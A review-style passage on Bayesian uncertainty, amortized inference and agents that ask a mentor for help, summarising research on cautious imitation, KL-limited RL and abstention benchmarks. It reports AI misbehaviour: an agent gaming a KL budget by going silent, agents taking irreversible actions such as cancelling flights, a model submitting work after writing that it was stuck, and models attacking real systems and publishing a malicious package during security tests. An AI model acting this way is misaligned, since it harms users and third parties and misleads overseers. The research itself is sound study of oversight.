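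For a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over the whole training set. The full run of 720 samples, spread over 512 processors, took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Separate runs produced mostly the same predictions but differed in some of the weights.

On ordinary test data, the Bayesian average was more accurate than a single network and an ensemble of 50 networks on two image datasets, and it also beat ensembles on a dataset of film reviews. Ensembles approximated the Bayesian average fairly well, and more closely than the standard form of variational inference, a method that needs less computation and fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

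The gain was smaller for recognizing unfamiliar images, an ability that matters more to an agent that asks for help. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often a classifier was more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the figure was 88 percent with HMC, 85 percent with an ensemble and 99 percent with a method designed for the task. When they were other small photographs that resembled the training images, it was about 86 percent with HMC and 85 percent with the ensemble.

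They then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, at five intensities each. HMC did worst of all the methods they compared. At high intensities, even a single ordinarily trained network was more accurate than HMC.

### Inputs that never varied in training

In a companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced the problem to inputs that are linearly dependent in the training data. The simplest case is an input that is always zero. Suppose the valve agent has 100 spare sensors that read zero throughout training:

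1. Each spare sensor's weight is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the fit. Its posterior is the same as its prior.
2. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and the sensors later all read 1, they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every hidden unit they feed.
3. In a linear model, this noise would cancel in the average over many samples. In a network with ReLU units it does not. A unit that should output zero outputs a positive number whenever the noise pushes it high enough, and it never outputs a negative number to balance this.

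The same thing happens when inputs vary but always satisfy some linear equation. The two gauges are an example, because the difference between their readings was always zero. The result also extends to convolutional networks if every small patch of every training image satisfies the same equation.

Using only the most probable setting of the weights avoids the problem. The prior peaks at zero, so the useless weights are zero in that setting and the spare sensors don't affect the network's output. Several approximate Bayesian methods also avoid the problem, which explains how a worse approximation to the posterior could give better predictions.

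The damage to accuracy isn't necessarily bad for a mentor-deferring agent, which doesn't need to act on the average. If the spare sensors come on, sampled networks with random weights will tend to disagree, and disagreement prompts the agent to ask the mentor. If the members of an ensemble had all learned to ignore the sensors, the agent would not ask. However, the sampled networks would also disagree if the change were harmless, such as dust on a camera lens, because the amount of disagreement depends on the prior's scale and not on the danger.

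The proposed repairs therefore have a drawback. Izmailov and colleagues found that *tempering* the posterior, which means raising it to a power above 1, could make the predictions much more robust to noise. But a power of 100 also makes the prior on an unused weight ten times narrower, so the samples disagree less about the input that changed. The companion paper proposes a new prior that improves robustness, but any prior that does so by shrinking the unused weights would have the same drawback.

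The finding still puzzled practitioners the following year. In a 2022 invited talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the speaker reported that high-quality inference often made predictions significantly worse far from the data, where people commonly expect Bayesian methods to behave more sensibly. By 2026, researchers were using improved samplers on small networks as a standard for judging faster methods.

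### Training a network to do the inference

Rerunning a sampler after every observation is far too slow for an agent. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. The designers simulate many datasets from processes drawn from a prior, and train one network to map a dataset to the posterior, or to its prediction for a new case. Each new dataset then needs only one pass through the network.

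The training objective affects which explanations the network gives probability to. Relative entropy, also called *KL divergence*, isn't symmetric, so it can measure the network's distance from the posterior in two ways. The forward version averages over explanations drawn from the true posterior and heavily penalizes a network that gives almost no probability to one of them. The reverse version averages over explanations drawn from the network, so it penalizes bad ones but hardly penalizes the network for leaving out a good one.

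*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared the forward and reverse versions on a range of statistical models. In one test, the network had to infer the weights of a small nonlinear model with one input. With the same transformer and the same flexible family of distributions, the reverse version had an average prediction error of 0.39 and the forward version 16.1. HMC had an error of 0.37, and random guessing about 66. The reverse version also generally predicted better.

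That is a reason to be cautious about using such a network as a top set. An estimator can predict well from one group of explanations while omitting a rival group that fits the data equally well, and a mentor-deferring agent needs both groups to detect that they disagree.

### The claim that more compute brings correct probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious plan for amortized inference, a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. One part generates theories of how the world works, in proportion to their posterior probability. The other part, the *inference machine*, is a network that answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. The system could serve as a guardrail against harm by other agents.

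Their argument that such a system improves with more compute runs as follows:

1. For any one theory, one can in principle calculate its prior times the probability it gives to the data. The hard part is adding this up over all theories, which turns the products into probabilities.
2. Some training objectives avoid the sum. *GFlowNets*, for example, train a network to generate theories in proportion to these products. If two theories have products of 0.003 and 0.001 and there are no others, the loss is zero only if the network generates the first 75 percent of the time.
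3. The loss therefore has a unique minimum, which is the exact posterior. A similar objective makes the inference machine's minimum the exact average over theories.
4. The system generates its own training examples from its theories, so it can't run out of them. Designers can keep enlarging the network and training it for longer.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that "we will always get improvements in performance" from a larger network. The unique minimum is an advantage over ordinary training, where many networks can have the same perfect score. But training may not reach that minimum, and the claim about convergence holds only under several conditions.

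The network has to find all the important theories. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. Patterns in the terrain help, but only visiting every spot guarantees success. In a flat landscape like the panel of 20 switches, where only one of a million theories explains the data and its neighbors give no clue, the network has to try about half a million theories on average before it finds the right one. Bengio and colleagues suggest supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that the system at least never misses one that people already know.

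With limited compute, the posterior also becomes biased against theories whose predictions are hard to compute, because the inference machine tends to underestimate how well a theory explains the data when it can't work out what the theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, since it leads the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of intractable quantum equations. But it is a problem for the safety proofs, because the true model could lose its weight if its predictions are hard to compute, and the martingale argument only protects it against losing weight through unlucky data.

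Questions must not assume anything to which the system gives zero probability, because the conditional probability would then be undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that this freedom could let hidden goals influence the answers.

The "correct" probabilities are the posterior's, so they depend on the prior and the class of theories. Bengio and colleagues want a class with no limit on the length of a theory, but they say the choice of language for describing theories is an important question. Compute also can't replace missing data. In the two-gauge example, the exact posterior is already available, but it doesn't show which gauge the mentor trusts.

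In their 2024 paper on the harm guardrail, Bengio and colleagues list related open problems: how to estimate the posterior efficiently, how to search it for a cautious but plausible theory while the agent waits, how to avoid blocking too many harmless actions, and how to correct for errors in a learned risk estimate. The agent that proposes the actions might learn to exploit those errors. They note that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A theory with a weight of one in 100,000 may belong in the top set, but a system that samples theories in proportion to their weight would need about 300,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of including it.

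According to the 2025 paper, researchers have so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

### A test against a known posterior

*Prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs) are the most developed form of amortized prediction. A PFN is a transformer trained on synthetic tables. It reads the labeled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Its training objective has a unique minimum, as in the Scientist AI plan, and its designers can generate as many training tables as they like.

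Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested how close such networks come to that minimum. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for the priors behind practical PFNs, so the researchers built a simpler prior in which a small random network with two hidden layers turns four input features into the probability of a yes-or-no label. They trained PFNs from scratch on 3.2 million tables made this way, then tested them on new random networks, 512 at each of two widths, with between 4 and 4,096 labeled rows. The true process was therefore always one the prior could generate.

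To get a reference, they sampled each posterior with a recent method, Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles. They ran 24 chains for every test task and kept 1,000 samples from each chain. Adding chains beyond about 12 barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the reference was close to exact.

On average, the PFNs came very close to it. This is the best evidence so far that a network can learn to do Bayesian inference rather than something that only resembles it. But with at least 1,024 labeled rows, a tenth of the inputs, mostly near the boundary where the answer changes from no to yes, accounted for more than 80 percent of the remaining error. With 4,096 rows, the large PFN's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of inputs. Its predictions were still well calibrated on average, so a calibration check would not have revealed these errors.

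Hülskamp and colleagues then multiplied the input features by 1.5, 2 or 3. This made the inputs unusual but didn't change the rule connecting features to labels, so the correct posterior was still the one the PFN was trained to imitate. With 64 or more labeled rows, the PFN's error grew steadily with the scaling factor. At 4,096 rows, the gap between the PFN and the reference exceeded the gap between the reference and an oracle given the true network.

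The features came from a normal distribution. At a factor of 1.5, a typical input was farther from the center than about 94 percent of four-feature training inputs. At a factor of 3, only about three in ten million training inputs were as far out. Choices about the pretraining tables that had hardly mattered before, such as their number of rows, now made a clear difference. How well the network approximates the posterior thus depends on the inputs it saw in pretraining, even when its prior contains the truth.

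A network with a small average error can also be badly wrong about a rare danger. Suppose the exact posterior assigns a disaster a probability of one in 100,000, and the network assigns it one in ten million. The network understates the risk a hundredfold, but this adds less than 0.00004 nats to its average log-loss, so training creates almost no pressure to correct it.

Separately trained PFNs still disagreed on some predictions after more training. For one architecture, increasing the number of training tables beyond about 10,000 reduced the rate of disagreement between two PFNs on real tables only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent. Making the networks six times larger reduced it from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors involve cases that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training objective.

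An ensemble that averaged eight full-sized PFNs beat its average member on all 51 real datasets in one benchmark, while sampling more weights around each member added at most 0.42 percent to the score. Disagreement among the members also grew on datasets unlike anything the prior generates, which is useful for an agent that asks for help. But Hülskamp and colleagues prove that disagreement doesn't reveal the part of the error that all the members share.

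### What a Bayesian imitator permits

Even exact inference over a class that contains the truth can be unsafe if another system exploits it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that seeks reward but has to stay close to a trusted *base policy*, a method developers commonly use when they train language models with rewards. The method limits the relative entropy from the agent to the base policy. If the base policy would follow some plan with a probability of 1 in 22,000, an agent that always follows that plan uses up about 10 nats of the limit.

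The limit works well if the base policy is the mentor's own, because taking an action the mentor would never take puts the agent infinitely far from the mentor. But designers usually have only an imitation of the mentor, and a Bayesian imitator gives some probability to anything it can't rule out. Training makes the imitator unlikely to exclude actions the mentor takes, but it can still allow actions the mentor never takes, so an agent can stay close to the imitator while being infinitely far from the mentor.

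The main theorem shows how much this allows when the imitator considers every computable policy and favors short programs. It uses almost the same construction as the pessimistic agent's μ_E:

1. Take any program ν that might describe the mentor, and an event E that has never happened. Let ν′ be a program that acts like ν until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward.
2. Describing E, the reward and the switch takes some number of extra bits, Δ. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
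3. Until E happens, ν and ν′ make the same predictions, so no data can change this ratio.
4. Once E happens, at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's probability supports pursuing the reward. The agent can do so at a total cost of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ is 100, the total cost is about 69 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action.

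A false model that agrees with all the data protects the pessimistic agent, because that agent prepares for the worst case, but a similar model gives a loophole to a reward-seeking agent tied to a Bayesian average. The loophole remains even under realizability, because the class contains every computable policy. More data from the mentor hardly helps either. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

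The theorem shows that some high-reward policy incurs only a small penalty. This is dangerous only if the agent can find such a policy and getting near-maximal reward would lead to a bad outcome. The second condition is plausible if the agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The training design kept the agent within a total of 10 or 20 nats of the original Mixtral over each 256-token conversation.

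With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral rating of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the original model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the agent used fewer nats per token. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of them.

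A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent with a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model imitating them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator towards simple behavior that people wouldn't show. It doesn't show that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to test the full theorem.

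To fix this, Cohen and colleagues replace the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one, which never gives an action more probability than the mentor would, as long as the mentor's true policy is in its top set. An agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the mentor, and it can't take an action the mentor would never take. They describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

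The remedy again requires the conditions of the original imitation theorem, including realizability and a small enough α. The agent must also be allowed to ask the mentor when no action is acceptable, since the top set may disagree about all of them. Nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble might be a step towards this, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations.

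## Tests with neural agents that ask for help

Researchers have built many neural agents that can ask for help. Most decide when to ask using a signal that takes much less compute than a top set, such as one network's confidence in its next action. Experiments on these agents are therefore only weak evidence about the theorems, but good evidence about what a practical agent would use instead of a top set.

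### Robots with an expert at hand

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used an ensemble's disagreement to decide when a learner could take over from an expert. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a robot run, this was safer than earlier methods and led to better learning. But the rule, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains, also requires the ensemble's average action to be close to the expert's, so the expert has to supply an action at every step. Comparing the two actions can catch a mistake that all the members share, but an agent can't make that comparison once it stops asking the expert. The results therefore don't show whether disagreement alone would have been enough. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead bases the handover on novelty and risk, within a budget of human interventions.

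### Asking after passing the coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a mentor to a CoinRun agent of the kind that runs past misplaced coins. The mentor was a second network, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the action whenever the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels. Each measure was calculated from the agent's preferences among its possible actions.

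With every measure, the agent reached more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked. No measure was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, so its questions usually came too late.

An agent that asked at random did significantly better with the same number of questions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because random questions are spread throughout the level. For example, an agent that asks on 10 percent of steps has a 65 percent chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, including the ten before it reaches the coin.

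They also tried Deep SVDD, a separate network that scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Even so, it only matched asking for help at random, and they found no connection between its requests for help and the coin.

To see how much better a query rule could be, the researchers trained two rules in the test levels themselves. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor acting alone. The rule given the raw image triggered requests for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal features triggered them on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. These requests tended to come near ledges, where many of the coins were.

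Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues probably go too far in inferring that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin still had some effect on their agent, and the second rule may have ignored coins because asking for help near ledges worked well.

Lack of capacity probably didn't cause the failure, since the mentor, also a network trained with the same algorithm, learned to find coins anywhere. The original problem was coverage, because the training levels had no misplaced coins. The query rule made things worse, since a better rule did well with the same features. But the better rule had trained in the test levels, which supplied the missing coverage, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the data.

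### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). Benjamin Plaut, who worked on the similarity-based guarantees, co-wrote both papers. The newer paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. In each, a novice that has mastered the training tasks faces altered ones, and an expert trained or programmed for the altered tasks can take over at any step. The novice never works with the expert before the test. Its score is its reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, combined over several penalty sizes.

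Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. None was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules that used the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. This is discouraging for practical versions of the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues, which asks for help when a situation is far from earlier ones. Deep SVDD learns a distance of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee that situations it places close together can safely be treated alike.

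Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the methods at a time to find which part limited performance. Selecting among the candidate query rules by their true test performance helped little in most environments. Replacing the candidates with networks trained in the test environments helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that current methods search too narrow a class of query rules.

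The improvement could have come from a richer class, which would support using more capacity, or from better coverage, since the replacement networks had also practiced with the expert on the test tasks. The design can't separate the two explanations. In 15 environments, query rules that used the raw observations did better than rules that used only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Training a network only to perform a task apparently doesn't give it easily usable information about when it will fail.

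### Language models that should decline to answer

Large language models have far more capacity than a CoinRun agent, and their training data cover far more situations. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models decline to answer when they should. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer, for instance because a detail is missing or the question assumes something false. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, leaves out the dog's weight.

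Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on how often Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights correctly abstained. Training two models for reasoning reduced their correct abstention by an average of 24 percent. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

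The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Each reasoning model had the same architecture and pretraining as its counterpart, so the drop came from later training. The Llama comparison suggests that more capacity would not have helped. However, all these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the effect seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward improved abstention. Describing in the prompt when to abstain also helped in the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues.

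### Agents that may ask a person

An agent often has to notice on its own that it lacks information it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing necessary information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. An agent could fill a gap only by asking a simulated person about it. Four leading models completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide what to ask.

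Part of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. On the database tasks, the best model asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps. If an agent has an independent 61 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four only 14 percent of the time. A mentor-deferring agent has the same problem if it must ask before every dangerous step.

The GPT models rarely noticed the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more of them in the database tasks, but in 45 percent of one category of its failures, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

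The models did well with full information, so they had the skill to do the tasks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights by rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant ones. Its questions and completion rate both improved. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. The network's size stayed the same, so its earlier failures came at least partly from training.

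Even an agent that notices a problem may do so too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. Some agents declined only after taking an irreversible step. For example, models canceled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and reported that the rebooking had failed.

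*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in when to ask for help. Waiting may give an agent evidence about whether it needs help, but it also risks an irreversible action, so help is most useful before the agent commits to an action. The canceled flights and the questions at CoinRun's right-hand wall are both cases of waiting too long.

In *AgentAbstain*, a model's skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to its ability to abstain. This again suggests that more capability won't solve the problem by itself. But the 17 models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show which of these affects the ability to abstain.

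Some models correctly judge that they should ask for help but don't ask when carrying out the task. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one form, a model saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and judged whether to check with the user first. In the other, it had to carry out the task with simulated tools and could ask the user questions at any time. Every model chose to ask less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. The largest reported drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 47.5 to 4.2 percent.

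Three of the models also took a test with explicit written rules about when to ask, and they followed the rules almost perfectly. The two forms of the main test differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action and whether the instructions mentioned permission, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. But designers can't rely on a model's answers about hypothetical actions to predict how often it will ask.

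*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied decisions such as loan approvals, where a model could act on its own prediction or escalate the case to a person. Some models were overconfident and acted when they should have escalated. Underconfident models escalated cases they could have handled. In this setting, a sensible query rule can fail because the confidence estimate it uses is wrong.

In all these tests, the language model's trained behavior determined when it asked for help. None of the tests compared this with a rule that takes the lowest estimate from a set of plausible models, so they don't show whether such a rule would have asked in time.

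### A mistaken belief about the real world

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, they classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly written that the systems were real at only about 1 percent of its actions. Lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain the mistaken belief, if the model held it. Anthropic questions whether it did, because stronger evidence changed what the model wrote,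 but its actions changed only once the evidence was unambiguous.

These were a few pre-release test runs, so they can't show how often such beliefs arise in ordinary use, or whether a mentor would have prevented the harm. Anthropic found no definite cause in the model's training. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but still attacked it, assuming that the exercise included it.

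### A guarantee that doesn't need a true model

An agent can also have a guarantee that doesn't depend on its model being right. *Conformal prediction* provides one by checking the model's probabilities against examples with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Someone might tell such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

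1. Before deployment, the designers collect example scenarios and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each example, a language model proposes four possible steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The designers record the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
3. They choose a threshold low enough for the correct option to pass in the desired share of scenarios.
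4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability passes the threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the designers want a success rate of at least 90 percent. They rank the examples by the probability of the correct option, from highest to lowest, and set the threshold at the 90th probability on the list. If a new scenario comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its correct option meets the threshold with a probability of at least 90 percent. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the right step at least 90 percent of the time.

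The argument requires the examples and the new scenario to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one source meet this condition. The argument holds even if the language model is badly wrong. GPT-3.5 tended to favor certain answer letters, yet it still achieved 87 percent against a target of 85 percent. It asked for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the main model in the study. Only the language model changed in this comparison, so it shows that a poor model makes KnowNo ask for help more often, whereas a poor model can make a Bayesian agent less safe.

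The guarantee is harder to use against rare disasters. With N examples, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/(N + 1) unless it keeps every option and so always asks for help. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which puts the limit at about 0.25 percent. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a million would take about a million labeled scenarios. The guarantee also holds only on average, like a PAC-Bayes bound.

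The ranking argument fails when the agent's actions change the situations it meets. The earlier valve agent, for example, saw only readings below 0.3 and learned "always shut". If the designers also calibrate it on those readings, it gives the correct option a high probability in every example, so they set a high threshold. If the agent's choices then let the pressure rise to 0.8, "shut" is still the only option that passes, so the agent doesn't ask. The correct option is now "open", and its probability is lower than the correct option's was in any example, so the new situation is certain to rank last. More weights wouldn't fix this, because the examples don't cover high pressure.

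Ren and colleagues solve part of this problem by treating a whole task as one calibration example. Each example is a sequence of situations in which every earlier step was correct, and its score is the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step. In a new task, as long as the correct step passes the threshold, either the robot takes it or the person chooses it, so the robot stays in the kind of situation the examples cover. If a correct step falls below the threshold, the whole task already counts as a failure under the guarantee, so what the robot encounters afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee.

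"Robots That Ask for Help" tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted food over several steps. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot planned correctly in 76 percent of 50 trials and asked for help at 58 percent of steps. A robot that never asked for help planned correctly in 41 percent of trials. The Bayesian agents eventually learn to ask less often, but this robot doesn't, because KnowNo's threshold stays fixed after calibration.

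Calibrating on whole tasks works when a robot can repeat similar tasks from a fresh start. For an agent that acts continuously in a world where some mistakes are permanent, the whole task is its lifetime. To set the threshold, its designers would need records of many complete, mistake-free lifetimes in the same kind of world.
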